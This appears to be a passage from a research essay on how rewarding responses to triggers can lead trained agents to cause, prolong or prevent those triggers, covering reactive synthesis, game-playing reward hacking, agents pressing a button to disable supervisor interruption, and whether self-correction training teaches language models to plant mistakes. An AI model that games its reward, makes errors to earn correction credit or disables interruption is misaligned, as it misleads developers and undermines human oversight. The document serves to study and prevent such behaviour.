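A run is one complete sequence of a controller's inputs and outputs, and different inputs can lead to different runs. Majumdar and colleagues also require that, after any finite beginning of a run, the environment still has some way to continue that fulfills its assumptions. This rules out the robot that settles in its neighbor's corner but allows the one that waits its turn. If the environment then fulfills its assumptions whenever it can, both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. Even with the extra requirement, the new algorithm's running time grows with the size of the game at the same rate as the standard algorithm's.

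Obliging games generalize this idea. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) defines them as games in which the system has a strong objective, which every run must satisfy, and a weak objective, which must remain achievable from every point a run can reach. A strategy that meets both requirements is "graciously winning". Suppose there are several kinds of request, and the strong objective is that if every kind keeps arriving, the system keeps granting every kind. The system could satisfy this trivially by making sure that one kind eventually stops arriving. If the weak objective is that every kind keeps arriving, the system must always leave the environment a way to keep sending them all.

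*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks systems by how well they cooperate, based on whether the assumptions and guarantees hold on every run or only remain possible. Of 128 combinations, 14 are distinct and nontrivial. The paper illustrates some of the levels with an IT provider that promises, whenever a customer's computer breaks, to deliver a new one or send a technician who fixes it and brings free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic jams eventually clear and that a technician who can get through will eventually succeed. However, the provider itself can block the road.

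| What the provider does | Does it keep its promise? | Can the assumptions still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | Not once the computer breaks | No |
| Blocks the road and sends only supplies | Only if the computer recovers by itself | No |
| Leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Yes |
| Blocks the road and delivers new computers | Always | No |
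| Leaves the road open and delivers new computers | Always | Yes |

All five providers satisfy "assumptions imply guarantees", so ordinary synthesis could return any of them. Bloem and colleagues' procedure looks for the highest level that the specification allows, and the resulting system moves up a level during operation if events make that possible. The ranking does not order the technician's employer relative to the provider that delivers computers behind a roadblock, because one does better on the assumptions and the other on the promise. The paper's statement that the first provider keeps its promise on no run is a small slip, because the promise holds vacuously if the computer never breaks.

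Bloem and colleagues exclude the weaker requirement that at least one run be good from their main ranking. A system could satisfy it with a single good run and behave arbitrarily once the environment departed from that run. A requirement that applies at every point would still constrain the system after that departure.

Later methods refine these ideas. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, by Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, describes "kind controllers", which do not prevent any of the assumptions about the environment from holding, even where the specification would allow it. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) deals with environments that satisfy only some of the assumptions. Its method computes a strategy in advance for each possible subset of assumptions, then switches between strategies according to what the environment does.

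### Asking for one interesting run

Non-vacuous synthesis uses the weaker requirement, though mainly to prevent a different fault. For each part of a formula, the tool makes the substitution from the vacuity test and requires at least one run on which the altered formula fails. Such a run, called an interesting witness, shows that the part makes a difference.

For G(request → F grant), replacing the grant with "false" gives "no request ever arrives", so any run that contains a request is a witness. Every system has such a run because the environment is free to send a request, so requiring one adds nothing. Replacing the request with "true" gives "grants keep coming", so a witness is a run on which the grants eventually stop. Requiring such a run excludes any system that issues grants forever whether or not anyone asks.

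Ordinary synthesis produces that kind of system. For an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients, the smallest solution the synthesis tool PARTY found was a two-state machine that grants each client access in turn and ignores their requests. PARTY's non-vacuous version requires witnesses, and it can be run again to find a system with more of them.

Its developers tested whether this helps with incomplete specifications by deleting some clauses from each of three complete arbiter specifications and running the tool on what was left. One set of deleted clauses had forbidden unnecessary grants. In all three cases, the tool took one to four rounds to produce a system that also satisfied the deleted clauses. On a benchmark of 164 specifications with a one-hour limit, the non-vacuous version timed out on only three that the ordinary version could solve.

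This evidence is encouraging but limited. The three arbiters are small, the developers chose which clauses to delete, and they stress that such recovery is not guaranteed. Some specifications have no best system, because a larger system can always have more witnesses. Still, none of these added requirements gives the system a reason to generate requests.

### Who controls the trigger

In synthesis, whether it is safe to require only that a trigger can occur depends on who controls the trigger. The formula E F p requires the trigger p to occur on at least one run, and A F p requires it to occur on every run.

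If p is an input, such as a request, the system cannot produce it. E F p leaves the event to the environment, whereas A F p makes the system responsible for it. No system can satisfy A F p if the environment may never send a request, so the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable, and the designer learns of the mistake before building anything.

Reinforcement learning does not divide the labels between players, so the agent's own actions may cause the trigger. Bacchiani uses a version of Taxi, a standard grid-world benchmark, in which entering a maintenance-warning situation obliges the taxi to revisit the maintenance location. The taxi's own movement takes it into that situation. Likewise, in the office, A F p is achievable because the robot can push over a cup. Training will not raise an error in such cases and will favor whatever policy earns the reward.

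E F p also becomes much weaker, because the robot can create the required run itself. It could block the kitchen door on all but one day in a million and push over a cup on the remaining day. Some run then contains a spill, which satisfies the formula even though the robot has prevented nearly every accident.

Requiring that a spill be possible at every point, as in an obliging game, does not fix this by itself. Even with the door blocked, a spill is still possible if the robot has a cup within reach that it could spill. The designer has to require that a spill be possible without the robot's help, which means separating the robot's influence from everyone else's. In synthesis, the division into inputs and outputs provides much of that separation.

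Episodes that end create a further problem. On an infinite run, a request can still come after any quiet stretch. But at the last step of a day without a spill, no spill can follow, so a requirement that applies at every step fails on every quiet day and becomes F p again. To avoid this, the designer could stop applying the requirement shortly before the end of the day, while an accident is still possible.

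### Why a reward for each episode cannot express "can occur"

Even with a clear definition of "possible", there remains the problem of turning it into a reward. Suppose a robot tosses a weighted coin each morning. With probability x it leaves the cups alone, and otherwise it guards them. For any reward that depends only on what happens in the episode, its expected reward is

(1 − x) × (reward for guarding) + x × (reward for leaving),

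which is a straight line in x. A spill is impossible at x = 0 and possible at every x above 0. A reward that expressed "a spill can occur" and nothing else would have to give the same score for every x above 0 and a lower score at 0. No straight line does that. Recording more detail about each episode does not help, because the expected reward is still an average over episodes.

Majumdar and colleagues make the related point that a formula about single runs of a system cannot express "the target stays reachable." If every run satisfies such a formula, the runs left after some are removed satisfy it too. But removing runs can make an event impossible. In their example, a target state is reachable from everywhere until they discard all the runs except one that loops forever without visiting it.

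A reward may still happen to favor a policy under which the trigger can occur, but it may stop doing so if the costs change. In the office example, moderate bonuses for cleaned spills favor such a policy.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study what they call modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. Here, "possible" means what the environment permits from a given state, regardless of the agent's policy. For a known environment, they prove that some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal task does. But no single reward gives the right ranking in every environment unless the task could rank policies the same way without using the environment's dynamics at all.

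So in the office, a designer who knows that the kitchen has one door can deduct reward for every minute the robot blocks it, which discourages evasion without rewarding spills. The same reward would not penalize blocking a second door in another building. Skalse and Abate consider such environment-specific rewards contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue tasks in unknown environments. That objection seems too strict for a robot that works in one building, where listing a few forbidden obstructions is ordinary engineering. The main weakness of such a list is that it covers only the obstructions somebody thought of.

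### Setting a minimum probability

A designer could require that the trigger have probability at least ε, rather than merely be possible. This rules out the robot that allows one spill in a million days. Suppose the robot earns Rule A's reward, which favors guarding, but must also meet this minimum. It may randomize, and the natural accident rate is still 20%.

With ε = 0.3, the robot must cause some spills, because leaving the cups alone gives only a 0.2 chance of one. If it pushes a cup on a fraction x of days, the chance of a spill is x + 0.2(1 − x), which equals 0.3 when x = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so it must make a spill on 12.5% of days. With ε = 0.1, the robot can prevent some natural spills. If it guards the cups on a fraction y of days, the chance of a spill is 0.2(1 − y), which equals 0.1 when y = 0.5, so it may prevent half of them.

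The next table shows the robot's best policy for each of several floors and what that policy is worth to the designer. The designer's values are the same as before.

| Minimum chance of a spill | Best policy | Robot's expected reward | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always guard | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | Guard on half of days, otherwise leave | 0.97 | 0.972 |
| 0.2 | Always leave | 0.96 | 0.944 |
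| 0.3 | Make on 12.5% of days, otherwise leave | 0.93 | 0.916 |
| 1 | Always make | 0.75 | 0.720 |

A floor of 1 is equivalent to A F p, so floors range from no requirement to a compulsory daily spill. A moderate floor does much less damage than Rule B, but it leaves the robot's incentives unchanged only when ε equals the natural rate, which the designer may not know and which can change. If the office switches to cups with lids and accidents fall to 10% of days, a floor of 0.2 requires the robot to cause spills on 11% of days. If accidents rise to 40%, the same floor lets the robot prevent half of them.

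Rare triggers are again the worst case. Suppose spills happen on 1% of days and a designer who wants to see more cleaning sets a floor of 10%. To meet it, the robot must push a cup on about 9% of days, which means it causes roughly ten of every eleven spills.

Enforcing the floor is a separate difficulty. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward of the usual step-by-step kind ranks policies in the same way as "maximize one reward, subject to a minimum on another". In the office example, a robot given a fixed bonus for spills makes none if the bonus is below 0.2625 and one every day if it is above. At exactly 0.2625 it is indifferent, so no bonus makes it prefer a rate of 12.5%. Skalse and Abate note that special algorithms for constrained tasks exist, but someone still has to check compliance over many episodes. A floor of 0.3 implies an average of nine spills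 in a month of thirty working days, and a robot that never touches the cups will reach nine by chance in about one month out of eight.

Spills also count toward the floor no matter who causes them. Suppose ε matches the natural rate of 0.2, and the robot can make an easy spill on the tiles beside the mop cupboard, which earns it 0.85. It could guard the cups on 80% of days and make an easy spill on the other 20%, for an average of 0.954, slightly less than the 0.96 it earns by leaving the cups alone. But if guarding reduced its reward by less than 0.0125, instead of 0.02, this plan would earn more. The office would then have exactly the required number of spills, but the robot would have caused them all, and none would test whether it can clean a carpet.

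## Have trained agents caused or prolonged triggers for reward?

By the arithmetic so far, a well-trained robot under Rule B should push over a cup on every day it can. Trained agents have done similar things in games. Some spared an enemy so they could damage it again, and one repeatedly sacrificed a life to earn another. Most of the evidence is anecdotes like these. No published study appears to have added a non-vacuity requirement to an agent's reward and counted the triggers the agent then caused. The closest is Bacchiani's control experiment in FrozenLake.

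### Learners with nothing to gain from the trigger

In Bacchiani's FrozenLake example, an agent can reach the goal equally well by passing through "act", which obliges it to visit "reset" later, or by avoiding "act". The study measures a policy's vacuity as the share of its successful episodes that would still satisfy the specification if "reset" became impossible. The score is 1 for a policy that always avoids "act" and 0 for one that always enters "act" and then visits "reset".

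A high vacuity score does not show that the learner had an alternative, so Bacchiani also computes the lowest vacuity any sufficiently successful policy could have. In FrozenLake, this minimum is 0. To compare training methods, the study uses excess vacuity, a policy's score minus the average score of other learned policies that do about equally well on both the specification and the ordinary task.

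Fifty agents were trained under each of three rewards. The task-only reward does not depend on the specification. The sparse reward is given at the end of an episode that satisfies the specification, and the shaped reward is also given for progress toward satisfying it.

| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% confidence interval | Agents that avoided "act" (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
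| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is inferred from the published averages. This version of FrozenLake has no randomness, so a finished policy should follow a single route and score either 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports that 44 of the sparse agents had positive excess vacuity, and the counts shown reproduce all three averages. One task-only agent has no score because it did not satisfy the specification.

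Both routes earn the same under each of the three rewards, so the value gap is zero and the results don't show that sparse rewards encourage trigger avoidance. The training method affected only which of several equally good policies a learner settled on. An auditor therefore can't infer that a reward favors entering or avoiding a trigger just because an agent often or never enters it. The habit still matters, because an agent that has always avoided "act" has never shown what it would do after entering it, and Bacchiani recommends tests that force the trigger.

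In Taxi, all 15 learners, five for each reward, avoided the maintenance warning, so none of them had to revisit the maintenance location. The task-only learners avoided it even though their reward did not depend on the duty, so the avoidance alone does not show that the others were evading the duty. Bacchiani attributes the result to the environment. In a simulated water tank, the environment instead led agents to trigger a duty. The controller had to keep switching between open and closed, so the agents trained on the specification repeatedly triggered a duty to stay in the new mode for a while, and they fulfilled it.

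### An experiment that required the visit

In the control experiment, the agents had an incentive to visit or avoid "act", and all 50 in each group did as their objective required. Bacchiani chose two objectives that no single policy could satisfy, which rules out the ties that can arise when one formula implies the other. Bacchiani also compared how the two groups distributed their time over the grid, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The result was 0.618, well above the threshold of 0.026 based on chance differences between training runs.

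The two FrozenLake experiments allow a rough comparison. About 6 of the 50 sparse-reward agents entered "act" when the specification contained only the duty to reset, and all 50 did when the objective required a visit. Bacchiani did not design the experiments for this comparison, but the increase is what one would expect when a requirement like F p breaks a tie.

FrozenLake is still a weak test of whether agents will cause triggers for reward. Entering the square harmed nothing, so a designer would have had no reason to object. The visit was itself the goal, so the agents were doing what they were meant to do rather than exploiting an opportunity. The trigger also had no other way to occur, so the test can't show whether an agent would wait for other people's accidents or add its own, which is the important question in the office.

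A direct test would need a trigger that occurs naturally at a known rate and that the designer would prefer to avoid. The experimenter would train agents with and without F p and record what caused each trigger. A small grid world would be enough.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports a near example. Its cleaning world has 25 squares, four of them dirty, and a sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty. An agent trained on the sensor's readings covered dirt with rugs and delivered none to the bin. The agent hid messes but could not make them, because none of its actions created dirt. Adding such an action would probably not have changed much. The agent was rewarded for the change in the sensor's count, so dropping dirt would have lost it the same point that it regained by picking the dirt up. Several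 of the game agents below had rewards that did not cancel out in this way.

### Causing a trigger, letting it recur and waiting for it

An agent causes a trigger if the trigger would not have occurred without its action. An agent lets a trigger recur if doing the job properly would have stopped it. An agent waits if the trigger keeps occurring regardless of what the agent does. All three behaviors can earn reward repeatedly, but they do different kinds of damage. An agent that waits adds no triggers, and the designer loses only the work it neglects while waiting.

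*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behavior by AI systems, most of them told by the researchers involved. Such cases can show that a behavior happens, and often why, but not how common it is, because they were chosen for being surprising.

The clearest case of agents letting a trigger recur comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of a small army. Its designers rewarded the agents for reducing an enemy's hit points or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, slowly regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents repeatedly passed up chances to eliminate Protoss units, let the shields recover and damaged them again.

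The reward makes it sensible to spare a unit. Suppose a unit has 50 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Destroying the unit at once earns 100 points, but letting its shield refill before attacking again earns up to 50 more each time. The agents' attacks create the damage that the shield repairs, so the case borders on causing the trigger. But the decisive step is holding fire, which a designer who penalized only the actions that bring a trigger about could easily miss.

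*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes probably the best-known example of reward hacking, in which an agent waited for the triggers for its reward but didn't cause them. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the agent's developers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared by themselves after being hit. It turned in a large circle there, timing each lap to knock the targets over just as they came back. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

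*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the boat's behavior to faulty reward shaping. The points for targets were meant to guide the agent toward finishing the race, but they changed which policy was best. The progress terms in Bacchiani's shaped reward cannot change the best policy because they cancel out over an episode, so an agent that circled would lose on one part of the loop whatever it gained on another.

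Agents in a 2021 competition based on NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters, behaved much like the boat. According to Dharna and colleagues, many of the high scorers camped on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of pursuing the game's actual goal. But benefiting from a recurring event is not always a fault. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), an agent picked up a key that had reappeared after enough time and used it to take a different route from the one in the human demonstration. The developers had not known that keys could reappear. They report no sign that the agent stalled to make this happen, and the key helped it progress through the game.

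Cases in which an agent causes the trigger are rarer. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes one from the arcade game Qbert, in which a character hops between platforms while enemies chase it. The agent learned to jump off the edge so that an enemy would follow. It lost a life each time, but the enemy's death earned enough points to win the life back, and the agent then repeated the move. This closely resembles the cleaning robot's loop, since the agent accepts a loss each time to set up an event that is worth more. The loop was possible only because the researchers chose not to end an episode at the first death, so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives.

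A reward for repairing damage can lead to the same loop. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained with such a reward. The agent controls a team of creatures that lose health in battle. It earned reward when they regained health, because healing helps a player to progress, but it lost nothing directly when their health fell. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earned nearly 2.5 points, almost as much as visiting 500 new locations at 0.005 points each. Winning an important battle or completing a step of the story earned 2 points.

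Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur reached the first milestone in 94% of test episodes and the second in none. Pleines and colleagues attribute the failure to agents exploiting the healing reward. Agents in the other main experiments, which had the same flaw in the reward but varied the starting creature, the game's speed and the agent's memory, reached the second milestone in 53% to 93% of episodes. It is unclear from these completion rates whether the Bulbasaur agents sought out injuries or only healed those that occurred anyway, so this is a probable but not certain case of trigger manufacture. A language model rewarded for correcting its own mistakes could similarly gain reward by making mistakes to correct.

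### Agents that kept the trigger from occurring

Under the response requirement alone, an agent has an incentive to prevent the trigger instead, and some trained agents have done so. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to survive in a room where monsters throw fireballs, a scenario from the video game Doom. A fireball is the trigger and dodging it is the response. The agent earned reward for each time step it stayed alive, up to 2,100.

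The agent practiced in a simulation of the game, run by a neural network that had learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict what would happen next. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that extinguished it. These movements exploited a flaw in the network's predictions and would not work in the real game. Inside the simulation, though, the agent survived without having to dodge, so its success was vacuous in the sense that the response requirement allows.

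Ha and Schmidhuber made the flaw harder to exploit by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes the network's predictions more random. They then tested the trained agents in the real game.

| Temperature | Average survival in the simulation | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

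A policy of random moves survives for about 210 steps in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so the top row is not an example of trigger avoidance. Higher temperatures restored the fireballs and weakened the agent's control over them. In the cleaning robot example, weaker control brings f, the chance of a spill despite guarding, closer to the natural rate q, which makes guarding less worthwhile.

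Bacchiani reports how often agents avoided interruption in a task from Leike, Martic and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small environments for exposing unsafe behavior. A supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Agents that earned only the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. Another 100 agents were trained on a specification that forbade pressing it, and none did. They reached the goal half the time, the best possible result without the button. An interruption leaves the agent with no duty to perform, so this is not quite trigger avoidance as defined here. But the results show how consistently agents will prevent an event that lowers their reward, and that a plain prohibition can stop them when the designer has foreseen the exact action.

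### Learners that change what they will face

Whether an agent exploits a trigger depends on its training procedure as well as its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this in learners that can influence their own future inputs. Its main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easy to predict. The second strategy is similar to the robot making spills on the tiles beside the mop cupboard, where they are easy to clean.

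Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behavior would raise the learner's score, and "revealed" if the learner would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training. An incentive can be present but stay hidden. For example, pushing over a cup lowers the robot's reward at first and raises it only after the cleaning, so a designer might hope to hide that incentive by training the robot to value only the current step's reward.

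One of their experiments tests whether such short-sightedness is reliable. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately and adds one point to the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent that values only the current round should still defect, and agents trained by a simple standard method did.

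The behavior changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents then often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward and each learner's short horizon were the same as before, but selection favored learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. A designer could likewise check the robot's reward and horizon, find no reason for it to push cups, and then see it push them after switching to such a training method.

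Even without selection, agents trained with Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. When an agent that tends to repeat its moves cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so it credits the current move with a reward that the previous one earned.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. This lowered cooperation in the dilemma to nearly the level of ordinary training, but cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step.

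The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where showing users an article raised their interest in its topic and affected how likely they were to return. Population-based training produced more accurate recommenders than ordinary training, but they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so tests on weak recommenders would have been falsely reassuring. Because the simulation had users' reactions built in, its results are evidence about learning algorithms rather than real audiences.

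The concern has since extended to language-model agents. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking partly to the fact that an agent's actions change its later inputs, which gives it repeated chances to exploit small flaws in a specification.

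## Does rewarding corrections teach language models to make mistakes first?

For a language model, the trigger can be its own mistake and the response its correction. Developers want models to notice and correct their errors, and one obvious way to train this is to give extra reward for a correction. Suppose a right final answer earns 1, and replacing a wrong answer with a right one earns a bonus b. A model that already knows the answer earns 1 by giving it at once. If it gives a wrong answer first and corrects it with probability s, it earns s(1 + b) on average. With s = 0.95, giving a wrong answer first earns more on average whenever b exceeds about 0.053.

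The model is better placed than the cleaning robot to exploit this. Writing a wrong answer takes no more effort than writing a right one, so almost any positive value gap is enough to make causing the trigger worthwhile. The model can also choose a mistake that is easy to repair, such as a dropped minus sign rather than a bad plan for a proof. Schools can create the same incentive. A pupil who loses marks because his first draft had too few errors to correct may plant typos in the next one.

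Whether a model learns to make mistakes first depends on which parts of its output are rewarded, as well as on the size of the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote according to the reward assigned to it. Rewarding only the text of a correction encourages corrections without encouraging mistakes, but if the earlier answer is also rewarded, training makes mistakes that led to corrections more likely.

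### A bonus for improvement

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes SCoRe, the first detailed design to reward improvement. The model answers a question, reads an instruction warning that its answer might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was wrong. An automatic checker gives the two attempts rewards r₁ and r₂, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

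Kumar and colleagues were worried that the model would fail to learn to correct mistakes, not that it would plant them. When they rewarded only the second attempt, the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. This worked as well as learning to correct on the training questions, because a right first answer needs no correction, but it would not help with a new question that the model got wrong. They wanted the model to practice correcting, much like a designer who adds F p because the robot rarely has anything to clean.

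SCoRe trains the model in two stages. In Stage I, only the second attempt earns reward, and a penalty weighted at 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming keeps first attempts close to the original model's. In Stage II, both attempts earn reward, and the second also receives a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. The only penalty remaining in this stage is a much weaker general one, weighted at 0.01.

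Let γ be the weight that the first attempt's credit gives to reward earned on the second. The first attempt's return is then

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = r₁(1 − γα) + γ(1 + α)r₂.

Two right answers return 1 + γ, and a repaired mistake returns γ + γα, which is γα − 1 more. A model that knows the answer can therefore get a higher return by erring first only if γα exceeds 1. The next table gives the returns for α = 10.

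| First attempt | Second attempt | Second attempt's reward | First attempt's return, γ = 0 | First attempt's return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 1, a model that knew the answer would gain by erring first even if it repaired only one mistake in five. Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0 in their main experiments, so a wrong first answer earned nothing, whatever followed. A diagram in the conference version (2025) confirms that the bonus applies only to the second attempt. By then the first attempt's reward, r₁, is fixed, so the best second attempt is the right answer regardless of α. The bonus makes training reinforce repairs more strongly without changing which answers are best.

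The safety of the design therefore depends on γ. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, and with γ = 1 any such value would reward making a mistake first. Their only test with a positive γ used γ = 0.8 and α = 1, just below the threshold, where two right answers return 1.8 and a repaired mistake returns 1.6. The model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. This fits the formula, but the test doesn't show what happens above the threshold.

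The SCoRe paper's measurements give a rough idea of how strongly training would have favored wrong first answers at γ = 1. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones when asked to look again, and corrected about 10% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the average return would have been −1.30 for a right first answer and 1.07 for a wrong one. Ordinary trial and error would therefore have favored mistakes, even if the model had no plan to deceive. After SCoRe training, the model spoiled about 2% of its right answers and corrected 14.5% of its wrong ones, so the average returns would have been 1.74 for a right first answer and 1.60 for a wrong one. These averages are only a guide, since the questions a model gets wrong are usually harder than the ones it gets right.

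The incentive exists because the bonus only counts progress made after the first answer. If the first answer also earned αr₁, the progress terms would cancel over the two attempts, as Bacchiani's do over an episode. With γ = 1, a right first answer would be worth 1 more than a corrected mistake, whatever the value of α.

In Kumar and colleagues' runs, the bonus does not seem to have harmed first answers. The model got 60.0% of MATH problems right on its first attempt with or without the bonus. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it.

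### Crediting only the correction

Later methods prevent the same problem in other ways. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), a model that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, training rewards only the tokens of the reflection, not those of the failed attempt or the retry.

Bensal and colleagues also collected the failures before training began, by sampling up to 64 responses to each question and keeping the questions the model sometimes got wrong. They did this for efficiency and consider it equivalent to learning from successes and failures as they occur. The two are not quite equivalent for planted mistakes, because only a model that trains on live attempts can affect how many failures it gets to reflect on.

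*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines ordinary training with practice on past errors. The model first answers mathematics problems for the usual reward, and its wrong answers go into an "error pool" if it solves the problem between a third and two thirds of the time. Every five rounds, the model receives some of these problems again with its wrong solutions attached, analyzes each error and writes a corrected solution. A right correction earns reward, but the resulting update applies only to the tokens of the analysis. Because the original mistake is now part of the prompt, the reward for correcting it does not reinforce it, and the ordinary training has already discouraged it. The model's errors still determine what goes into the pool, but the model is not rewarded for adding to it.

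*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to single steps of a solution. Its method gives the model a solution that already contains a wrong step and trains the model to prefer correcting that step over continuing from it. An earlier training stage directly lowers the probability of such wrong steps.

In OpenAI's confession training, which the company described in December 2025, a model completes a task and then reports any misconduct. The report's score does not affect the task score, so admitting misconduct cannot raise the task score. For full protection, the report's score must also not be used to train the model's work on the task, and an honest report of good conduct must score as well as an honest admission. Otherwise a model could gain by misbehaving and then admitting it.

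### When the first answer shares the credit

Some methods still let a model earn reward by making a mistake and correcting it, and rely on the size of the rewards to discourage this. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution until a check approves it. One version of the method gives the whole response +1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is not, so earlier wrong solutions are also rewarded when the last one is right. A response that corrects a mistake therefore earns as much as one that is right the first time. This discourages mistakes the model might fail to correct, but not those it is certain to correct.

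Another version scores each solution and each check separately, at +1 or −1, and credits each only with its own score, so a wrong solution always gets −1. Even if training added up the scores, planting mistakes would gain nothing, because a wrong solution (−1) and a check that correctly rejects it (+1) cancel. Ma and colleagues also start by training the model on example responses that contain mistakes, but they have it imitate only the checks and the final right solution, so that it does not learn to copy the mistakes.

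The Self-Disagreement method in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) comes closer to rewarding mistakes. It is meant to teach a model when to give way in an argument. The model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context. It then decides whether the opposing answer is right and gives a final answer. Training treats the first and final answers as a single trajectory, so the reward for the final answer also applies to the first.

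The model earns 1 for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct ruling and 1 for a correct final answer. A correct final answer earns 2 instead if the first answer and the opposing one were both wrong, since the model then has no correct answer to adopt. So if its ruling is correct, the model earns 2.4 in total whether it answers correctly both times or makes a mistake and corrects it without help.

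The tie assumes that the model keeps its right answers. If it abandons one, it loses the reward for the final answer and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Suppose the model keeps right answers with probability k when the opposing answer is wrong. If its rulings are equally good in both cases, erring first earns more on average when the model can repair the planted mistake with probability above 0.25 + 0.75k. Before training, the open model Qwen3-8B kept about 53% of its right answers when the opposing answer was wrong, so the threshold was 65%. After training it kept 89%, raising the threshold to 92%. The incentive to err first is therefore greatest early in training, before the model has learned to keep its right answers. It is also smaller than calculated here, because the opposing argument may find the right answer, and the repair then earns only 1.

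Abbasloo and Cheng write that the exploit of degrading the first answer, so that there is always something to correct, is real and "has been observed in this codebase", but they don't say how often. This brief remark is the closest thing to a reported case of a language model making mistakes in order to correct them. The exploit did not visibly affect the runs they report. After Self-Disagreement training, Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 55.6% of the time, compared with 54.1% after training on first answers alone. For Gemma-2 9B, another open model, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%.

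### Could an outer loop restore the incentive?

Chat models are often trained by having a human or an AI judge compare several single replies to the same conversation, then favoring the better ones. The judge may prefer a reply that openly corrects an earlier mistake to one that was simply right. But if only the last reply receives credit, the correction doesn't reinforce the earlier turns. The model should then learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them, as in SCoRe with γ = 0.

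According to the mistake-seeding hypothesis, an outer loop around this training could restore the missing credit. Suppose a developer trains many models in stages, has each model practice on its own conversations from the previous stage, and discards the lowest scorers at the end. A model that made simple mistakes in its early conversations would have easy corrections to make later, and might be kept because of them. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training can favor giving up reward early to get more later, though in much simpler learners.

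A developer can also create such a loop by choosing among versions of a single model. Kumar and colleagues, for example, saved several versions during each training run and kept the one with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus for improvement, the choice would have favored versions with more mistakes to repair, even with γ at 0. Making and then repairing a mistake on a further 10% of questions would have raised a version's total reward by 0.9, compared with a total of about 1.7 at the accuracies measured after training.

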